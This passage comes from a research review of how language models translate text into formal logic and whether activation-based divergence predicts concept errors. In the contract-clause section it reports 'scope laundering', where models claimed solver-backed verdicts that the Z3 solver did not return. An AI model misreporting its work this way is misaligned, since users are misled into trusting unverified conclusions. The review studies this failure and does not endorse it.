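true, which means that the premises hold and the conclusion does not. If no such situation exists, the conclusion follows. The model decides what terms cover at the start, when it chooses the terms and judges whether two phrases mean the same thing. The solver treats each term as an arbitrary symbol, so "bird" could stand for anything.

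Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of open models and prompts vote on whether each of 960 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) was valid. They used the solver Z3 to settle only the 76 cases where the vote was 3–2. Z3's answer differed from the majority's in 30 of these cases, and it was right in 19 and wrong in 11. Overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%.

All 11 wrong decisions were rejections of valid syllogisms. A translation error usually breaks the link between premises and conclusion and rarely creates one. When the researchers used Z3 for every syllogism, it correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid ones but only 52.2% of the valid ones.

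Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute all 11 to misread structure. In one of their three examples, the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass" apparently lost a negative and became "no humans are made of glass". In another, the model treated "birds" and "class of birds" as different terms, so the premises no longer connected.

The fault in the remaining example lies in the encoding, which people designed. The argument is that all roses are flowers and no flower is a tree, so some trees are not roses. This conclusion requires trees to exist, but the system's formulas assume existence only for the subject of each "all" or "no" statement, here roses and flowers. Z3 would therefore reject the argument even if the model translated it perfectly. Of the three examples, only the one about birds concerns what a term covers.

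### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Real documents leave out much of the information a solver needs. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested this with clauses from non-disclosure agreements. Five models translated a clause and a claim about it into logic, and could correct faulty code up to three times. Each model then used the formulas to classify the claim as entailed by the clause, contradicted by it or neither ("neutral"). The solver Z3 classified the claim from the same formulas.

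| Model | Accuracy of model's verdict | Accuracy of Z3's verdict | Code still invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "neutral" would score about 48%. Invalid code accounts for much of Z3's poor results. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it causes 23.6 of the 54.7 percentage points of error. The ranking for Claude is uncertain, because the paper's detailed error rates add up to about 12% for Z3 and 20% for Claude's own verdicts, which would put Z3 ahead.

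Each model was told to reach its verdict by running the Z3 solver, but models often reported that a clause entailed or contradicted a claim when Z3, given the same formulas, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and found it in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% excluding cases with invalid code). A user who saw only the verdict would wrongly think the solver had confirmed it.

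Most of Z3's other errors were missed entailments. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Z3 returned "neutral" for 21.5% of all examples when the right answer was entailment, and "entailment" for only 1.1% when the right answer was neutral. The formulas usually lacked an assumption that connected the clause to the claim. Models also added rules that weren't in the clause. When one translated a clause about returning materials, it added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract.

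Missing assumptions can be hard to tell apart from disagreements about terms. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The researchers labelled the claim that this may include spoken information as neutral, because counting speech as a form of disclosure requires an extra assumption. Many readers would say that "disclosed" already includes speech. The two human annotators agreed on 81% of examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral.

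### Wrong formulas with the right verdict

A wrong translation can also go unnoticed when the solver still gives the right answer. Suppose a problem asks whether a number can be greater than 5 and less than 10. The correct formula is x > 5 ∧ x < 10. If a model writes x < 5 ∧ x < 10 instead, the solver still returns the correct answer, yes.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, a 2026 paper by Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, defines this kind of failure by comparison with a reference formula. A formula s and its reference s* are equivalent if the solver finds that both

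s ∧ ¬s* and s* ∧ ¬s

are impossible. In the example, x = 3 satisfies the wrong formula but not the correct one, so they are not equivalent. The failure occurs when a formula runs, gives the same verdict as the reference and is not equivalent to it. This was true of 260 out of 950 formulas (27%) that models had written for 197 problems. The researchers had already excluded formulas that did not run.

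The verdict alone can't reveal these errors. If a right formula and a wrong one have the same verdict, any score computed only from the verdict is the same for both, so its AUC is 0.5. Checking the formula against the text works better. Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no when shown a problem and a formula, and it reached an AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five attempts. On six datasets with other styles of logic, the trained model's AUC ranged from 0.642 to 0.964.

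"Wrong" here means different from the reference, and a reference can be incomplete. On a set of disputed formulas, the trained model predicted equivalence much better than an ordinary model used as a judge (0.907 against 0.654). The ordinary judge did better (0.778 against 0.679) when the target was instead a language-model panel's interpretation of the problem.

The trained model's scores also brought only a modest practical gain, about two percentage points. The system answered 65.5% of questions correctly with a single translation, and making several translations and voting added about nine points. Using the trained model's scores as well brought the total to 76.8%.

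### Scoring the terms separately

To find out how often models misread terms, researchers need to score the choice of terms separately from the logic. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) do this in *GinSign*, which translates instructions for robots and other automated systems into temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. "Eventually pick up the package from room A" becomes

◇ pick_up(package1, roomA)

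The symbol ◇ means "at some point", pick_up is a predicate, and the package and the room are its arguments. GinSign first chooses a predicate from the system's list. It then looks up which types of argument the predicate takes and chooses among items of those types. This stops GinSign from choosing a room as the object to pick up, but it can still choose the wrong package.

The table shows how often GinSign and an earlier system, Lang2LTL, each produced the right logical form, and how often the terms were also right.

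| Setting | Lang2LTL, form | Lang2LTL, form and terms | GinSign, form | GinSign, form and terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 95.0% |

Checking only the logical form would reveal no mistakes by Lang2LTL. The warehouse is hardest because instructions often use different words from the system's names, such as "bookbag" for an item listed as a backpack.

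In the warehouse setting, GPT-4.1 mini did much better on predicates than on arguments, with F1 scores of 98.4% and 51.6%. It had five predicates to choose from but 82 possible arguments, which may explain some of the difference. GinSign's small model scored 100% on predicates and 94.2% on arguments, but it had trained on the warehouse's vocabulary. Versions trained only on the other two settings scored about 64 to 65% on warehouse arguments.

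### How many of these failures are about concepts?

The table sorts the failures by their most likely cause.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Wrong name for a unit; incomplete or misnumbered synthesis steps; unreadable extractions from syllogisms; invalid code for contracts |
| Missing information | Unstated assumptions in contracts; invented assumptions that fill the gaps |
| Schema design | No field for a hotel's minimum stay; a schema that doesn't fit unlabelled tables |
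| Concept misreading | Wrong items in robot instructions |
| Mixed or unclear | Missed chemicals; wrong solver decisions on syllogisms; wrong formulas with the right verdict |

Only one of these 12 kinds of failure is mainly about what a term covers, and up to three more may be partly about it. Scope laundering, in which a model reports a result that the solver did not give, fits none of the causes. Even the errors in robot instructions are mostly about which object a phrase refers to, and a model with a good concept of a backpack could still make them. None of these studies tested for the clearest kind of concept failure, in which a model applies a class to things that fall just outside it, or reverses a subclass link, and so causes an otherwise sound system to make a wrong decision.

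The count covers kinds of failure, not how often each occurs, and it probably understates concept misreading. A program detects invalid code automatically, but a misread term passes every check, and people find it only by comparing the output with human labels or a reference formula. Developers who log only rejected outputs will therefore record many syntax errors and few misread concepts.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate faulty translation from faulty reasoning. The system translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic twice, once directly and once after restating the step more strictly. If the two versions disagree, or if an apparent error disappears after a small rewording that still fits the text, the system attributes the problem to the translation. But the two versions will also agree if they share a misreading, such as treating whales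 as fish.

Developers can get stronger evidence of why a model failed by fixing one possible cause at a time. They can enforce the output format, supply the missing definitions and assumptions, and correct the schema, retesting the same cases after each change. Wu and Xiao tested one of these fixes on redefined business terms, and supplying the definitions removed most of DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors. Errors that remain after all these fixes are the most likely to come from the model misreading a concept.

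## Does measured divergence predict failures?

Measuring divergence inside a model might help developers predict which concepts it will misread under an ontology or a logic checker. As of early December 2026, no study appears to have tested this directly by scoring concepts for divergence in a model's activations and then checking whether the same model fails on those concepts under such constraints. Related research suggests that internal measurements can predict some failures within a single model. The evidence that they predict which of several models will fail is more mixed, and simpler information, such as how well known a subject is, sometimes predicts failures almost as well.

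### The closest studies

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) is about models that turn questions into database queries. A model must first choose the tables and columns that a question refers to, and a wrong column can still produce a valid query. The researchers train a small classifier on each layer's activations to flag the token at which the model departs from the correct choice. This method needs the activations for each question, so it can catch an error in progress but can't identify beforehand which terms the model misreads.

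Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a similar monitor for tool calls, which must name an existing function and give it suitable arguments. They compared a classifier on final-layer activations with a slower method that makes the same request three times and checks whether the calls agree. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a call was right.

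| Model | Classifier on activations | Agreement among repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 93.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 94% |

The classifier may be weaker than it looks. The slower method's other scores imply that about 24% of calls were wrong for the first two models and about 11% for Qwen. If Healy and colleagues tested both methods on the same mix of calls, a program that never flagged an error would be right about 76%, 76% and 89% of the time, and would beat the classifier on two of the three models.

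In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), models had to copy text codes for molecules into a formal planning language. They kept splitting or rewriting the codes, even with explicit instructions about the format. The paper attributes this to poorly aligned representations, but malformed output alone isn't enough to establish what is wrong inside a model.

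Theory doesn't resolve this either. Mathematicians have proposed conditions that guarantee a network learns the right concepts, but Marconato and colleagues point out that nobody yet understands how this work relates to reasoning shortcuts when the guarantees don't hold.

### Predicting which model will fail

The best evidence that measured divergence does not predict failures comes from research on grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from each model's activations. They then counted how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", using the 67 sets of pairs in the BLiMP benchmark.

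Models with better probe scores did hardly any better on the sentence pairs. Across the benchmark, no probe explained more than 5% of the variation in accuracy (adjusted R²), and none of the three relationships was statistically significant. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena showed a significant link, which was the agreement between words such as "herself" and the person they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious even about this result, because a control probe trained on word meanings instead of grammar significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. A model whose activations are better organised in general could do well on both a probe and a benchmark without the probe score explaining the benchmark score.

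With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. It also tested grammar rather than class membership. But researchers who expect a taxonomy probe to predict taxonomic errors are making the same assumption, that probe results predict a model's errors, and it did not hold in this study.

Two other studies give more support to a link between divergence and failure, though neither compared a model with a curated graph. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) trained models to be bad at predicting human brain activity while keeping them good at modelling language. These models did substantially worse than matched ones on over 200 language tasks. Changing the models gives better evidence of a cause than only comparing existing ones, although the training may have damaged more than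 the resemblance to brain activity. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models failed less often when their image and text representations were better aligned.

A model's taxonomic knowledge also doesn't determine how well it performs. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compared text-only models with versions also trained on images. The two groups had similar taxonomic knowledge but differed in how well they used it in a task. Two models could therefore have the same divergence score for "bird" and fail at different rates. A developer who has already chosen a model needs to compare concepts within that model instead.

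### Predicting which concepts will fail

A divergence score can pick out a model's unreliable concepts only if it differs from one concept to another. *TaxoSAE* (2026) found such variation when it trained sparse autoencoder features to match a small animal taxonomy and tested them on 24 animals left out of training. The features put the animal in the right middle-level class, such as mammal, for 63.9% of questions. They were right at least 99% of the time for 12 of the animals, and most errors came from a few others, including the owl, the sparrow and the cod. Some of these errors may come from the autoencoder, since the test measured what the features recovered, not whether the model itself misclassified the animals.

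To predict failures, a divergence score would also need some connection to behaviour. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared models' word associations with their activations, using 5,000 common nouns and eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model was given a word with 16 others and chose the two most closely related to it. In the other, it freely named five associated words. The researchers used the answers to calculate how similar each pair of nouns was, then compared the results with how similar the model's activations were for the same pair.

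The average correlation was between 0.35 and 0.46 for the first task, depending on the text used to obtain the activations, but only 0.14 to 0.20 for free association. Answers from the first task also helped to predict similarities for words left out of the analysis, but according to the online summary of *From Associations to Activations*, they explained only about 2 percentage points more of the variation than a baseline built from older word vectors and other language models. Behaviour and activations are clearly related, but the study used behaviour to predict activations, and its tasks had no right or wrong answers, so it can't show that an unusual arrangement of vectors leads to errors.

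Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, provide the strongest evidence that internal geometry can forecast failures. They predict whether a model will fail on a question without giving it that question. For example, a model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but still get the birth year of the author of *1984* wrong. Lu and colleagues take the activation at the last token of each simple question and subtract the average for questions of a similar kind. For the two resulting vectors a and b, their measure of interference reduces to

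interference = |cos(a, b)| / 2

If the vectors are perpendicular, interference is 0. If they overlap, the theory is that later layers have trouble separating the two pieces of information.

When Lu and colleagues grouped such questions by interference in Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. The relationships were similarly strong in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Correlations between group averages exaggerate how well a measure predicts single questions, but interference also identified individual failures better than the baseline did. It worked for facts in other languages too, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

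However, this study doesn't measure divergence. Lu and colleagues kept only cases in which the model answered the simple questions correctly, so they predicted failures to combine known facts, not failures caused by a wrong concept. Their measure could also conflict with a curated graph. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vector for "bird" contains the vector for "animal", so the two should overlap. Lu and colleagues' measure would count that overlap as interference, while Park and colleagues' would count it as a match with the hierarchy.

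For ordinary factual errors, the results depend on why the model is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked two open models to complete 12,293 facts from Wikidata. They sorted the wrong answers by how much the output changed when they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. They called an error associated if the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer, and unassociated if it changed less. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be an associated error, because the model relies on a real link between Obama and Chicago. An unassociated error would be a guess at the birthplace of somebody the model knows nothing about.

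The table shows the AUC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by the model's internal reliance on the subject, so part of the difference between the columns follows from the definition. The result is still discouraging for constraint layers, because mistakes about near misses probably resemble the associated errors that are hard to detect. A near miss such as S3 is closely associated with the class it falls just outside, in this case "abelian group". A score designed for a single concept might do better than these probes, which look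 for a general sign of error.

Activations also have to provide information that a developer can't get from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this on cybersecurity questions in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first predicted errors from the question, the answer, the model's confidence and its consistency over several attempts. Then they added activations and measured the increase in AUC.

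In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to give the catalogue codes of software weaknesses and attack techniques. Activations raised the AUC for predicting errors by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was little room for improvement, because the code alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUC of 0.98. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a code missing from the catalogue, so a real code for the wrong weakness would count as correct. On multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification, activations added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full text of its responses.

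Failures may be easier to predict from activations that the model relies on. In one task in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, by Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), a model decides whether a price falls between two limits. They located the parts of the activations that carry the results of the two comparisons by copying those parts between prompts and checking that the answer changed as expected. To predict errors on altered prompts, such as ones with lira signs instead of dollar signs, they tested whether these parts still determined the answer. Across five kinds of task, their best method improved the average AUC on altered prompts by 13.84% over earlier methods. This favours scoring concepts on directions that affect answers, especially since relations that a probe can decode may be hard to steer.

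### How frequency can create a correlation

A rare concept may have both a high divergence score and a high failure rate even if neither affects the other, because the model has less text to learn it from. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a relation is much more likely to have a good linear representation if its subjects and objects often occur together in the training text. Bombieri and colleagues found that frequency also improves answers about ontology identifiers.

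In an invented example, a researcher tests a model once on each of 200 concepts. The model fails on 10% of common concepts and 40% of rare ones, regardless of their divergence.

| Invented data | Concepts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, low divergence | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Common, high divergence | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Rare, low divergence | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Rare, high divergence | 80 | 32 | 40% |
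| All low divergence | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| All high divergence | 100 | 34 | 34% |

Concepts with high divergence fail about twice as often overall, but divergence makes no difference among common concepts or among rare ones. The overall gap arises entirely because the high-divergence group contains more rare concepts, which fail more often.

Cheang and colleagues' results show how serious this problem can be with real data. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which a developer could look up without examining the model. Page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.87, not far below the 0.91 to 0.93 of the internal probes.

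Task difficulty can also produce a correlation between divergence and failure. A class with four defining conditions gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a class with one, and its vector may also be harder to estimate. Ambiguous names are another possible cause. "Ring" and "field" have everyday meanings as well as mathematical ones, so a researcher may measure a mixture of meanings and then attribute an error caused by the name to the mathematical concept.

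Errors in the graph are particularly misleading if researchers use the same graph to measure divergence and to grade answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a graph is wrong about 25 of 275 concepts and the model is right about all of them. Those 25 will count as both divergent and failed. Suppose also that 50 of the other 250 concepts are divergent, and that the model fails on 20% of both the divergent and the non-divergent ones. The failure rate is then 35 out of 75, or 47%, for divergent concepts and 20% for the rest, even though divergence doesn't predict failure where the graph is correct.

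*A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) reports that a model tends to know entities close together in a knowledge graph about equally well, and that how well it knows an entity is related to how many links the entity has. A failure predictor trained on owls and tested on hawks may therefore succeed by learning that the model knows birds well. Testing the predictor on whole branches of the graph that were left out of its training data would avoid this.

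### An experiment that would test prediction

Researchers could run the missing test on an open model with an ontology whose classes have formal definitions. They would need several hundred concepts. If the true correlation between divergence and failure were about 0.2, a typical study of 400 independent concepts would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.29, while one with 50 concepts would give −0.08 to 0.45.

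1. Choose 400 classes, and have experts check their definitions, remove ambiguous cases and write 40 test items for each. Half the items should be near misses that fail one condition, and half should be true members.
2. Use half of each class's items to measure divergence. Train a probe on statements about other classes, as Gangloff did, and test how well it separates this class's members from its near misses. The divergence score is 1 minus the AUC, so 0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Fix the layer and the method before looking at any failures.
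3. Have the same model classify the other 20 items for each class under a constraint layer that enforces the format and the ontology's axioms. Count a failure when the checker accepts a wrong classification. Repeat the test with the definition in the prompt, because divergence may matter only when the model has to rely on its own idea of a term.
4. Regress failure on divergence with controls for the confounders.
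5. Apply the same scoring method and the fitted regression, without changes, to an ontology from another subject.
6. Edit the model's representation of some divergent concepts, and check whether it then fails less often.

True members are necessary in the third step because a model could avoid every mistake on near misses by rejecting everything. For the fourth step, a suitable regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂F + β₃T + β₄A + β₅B

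Here p is the probability of failure on an item, D is the concept's divergence score, F is the logarithm of the concept's frequency, T is the task's difficulty and A is the ambiguity of the concept's name. B is the model's error rate on plain questions about the concept, without a constraint layer. Including B tests whether internal divergence helps predict failures beyond what those questions reveal. If D is measured in standard deviations and its coefficient β₁ is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in D multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5, which would raise a 10% failure rate to about 14%.

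Researchers should randomly choose half of the most divergent concepts and edit their representations towards the correct classification. They should make random edits of the same size to the other half. They then need to confirm that the intended edits reduced divergence, because otherwise unchanged failures would be uninformative. They should also test true members and unrelated concepts, because the edits could damage unrelated answers, as Sakata and colleagues' edits did, and that damage could outweigh any benefit.

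| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Divergence predicts failures with controls and in the unseen ontology, and edits reduce them | Strong evidence that divergence predicts failures and helps cause them |
| It predicts failures in both ontologies, but successful edits don't reduce them | Useful as a warning, but probably not a cause |
| It predicts failures only in the first ontology | The method may have fitted that ontology's names or subject |
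| Its effect disappears with controls, and the confidence interval excludes a useful effect | Evidence against prediction |

A wide confidence interval that includes zero would leave the question open. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large an improvement would be useful, such as a 0.03 increase in AUC over frequency and plain questions. They should also publish the results for each ontology separately, since a strong effect in one could hide the lack of one in the other.

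### Would the results apply to stronger models?

Most of the internal measurements described here come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outside researchers can't measure their activations, but the companies that own these models could run the same experiment.

Different models may have similar representations. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, the average similarity structure of the other models best predicted how a model arranged its nouns, better than the model's own answers did. But *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that much of this agreement comes from shared words. When researchers gave one model a sentence and another model a version with mostly the same words but a different meaning, the two models' representations often agreed almost as well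 as when both models got the same sentence. This was true of changes to grammar and to who did what, but not of changes to the scope of logical terms such as "not". Two models could therefore have similar vectors for "abelian group" and still give different answers about whether S3 is one.

Larger models may also make fewer errors, which would make it harder to test whether divergence predicts them. In Gangloff's tests, the model with 32 billion parameters separated near misses from true members much better than the one with 7 billion. The experiment would produce 8,000 classifications. A 20% failure rate would give researchers 1,600 failures to analyse, but a 1% rate would give them only 80, spread over hundreds of concepts. To detect the same effect in a stronger model, they would need harder near misses or many more items.

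Gideoni and colleagues argue that the mismatch between image and text representations comes from the data, so it should persist in larger models. We don't know whether the same is true of the mismatch between a language model and an ontology. Text contains many more casual uses of a word like "fruit" than botanical ones, which might keep the everyday meaning dominant, but a stronger model could learn to separate the two meanings.

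Reasoning models add another difficulty because they may write thousands of tokens before answering, and can recall a definition and check its conditions along the way. A divergence score taken from one token at the start might then predict little, since the model can correct an early mistake before it answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that interference may instead accumulate over the reasoning steps.

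Running the experiment on several sizes of the same open model, with and without long reasoning, would show whether the effect of divergence shrinks as models improve. If the effect stayed about the same from 3 to 70 billion parameters, that would be a reason to expect it in stronger models too. Outside researchers could try to estimate a closed model's divergence from its answers alone, but the modest correlations in Schiekiera and colleagues' study suggest that the estimates would be rough.
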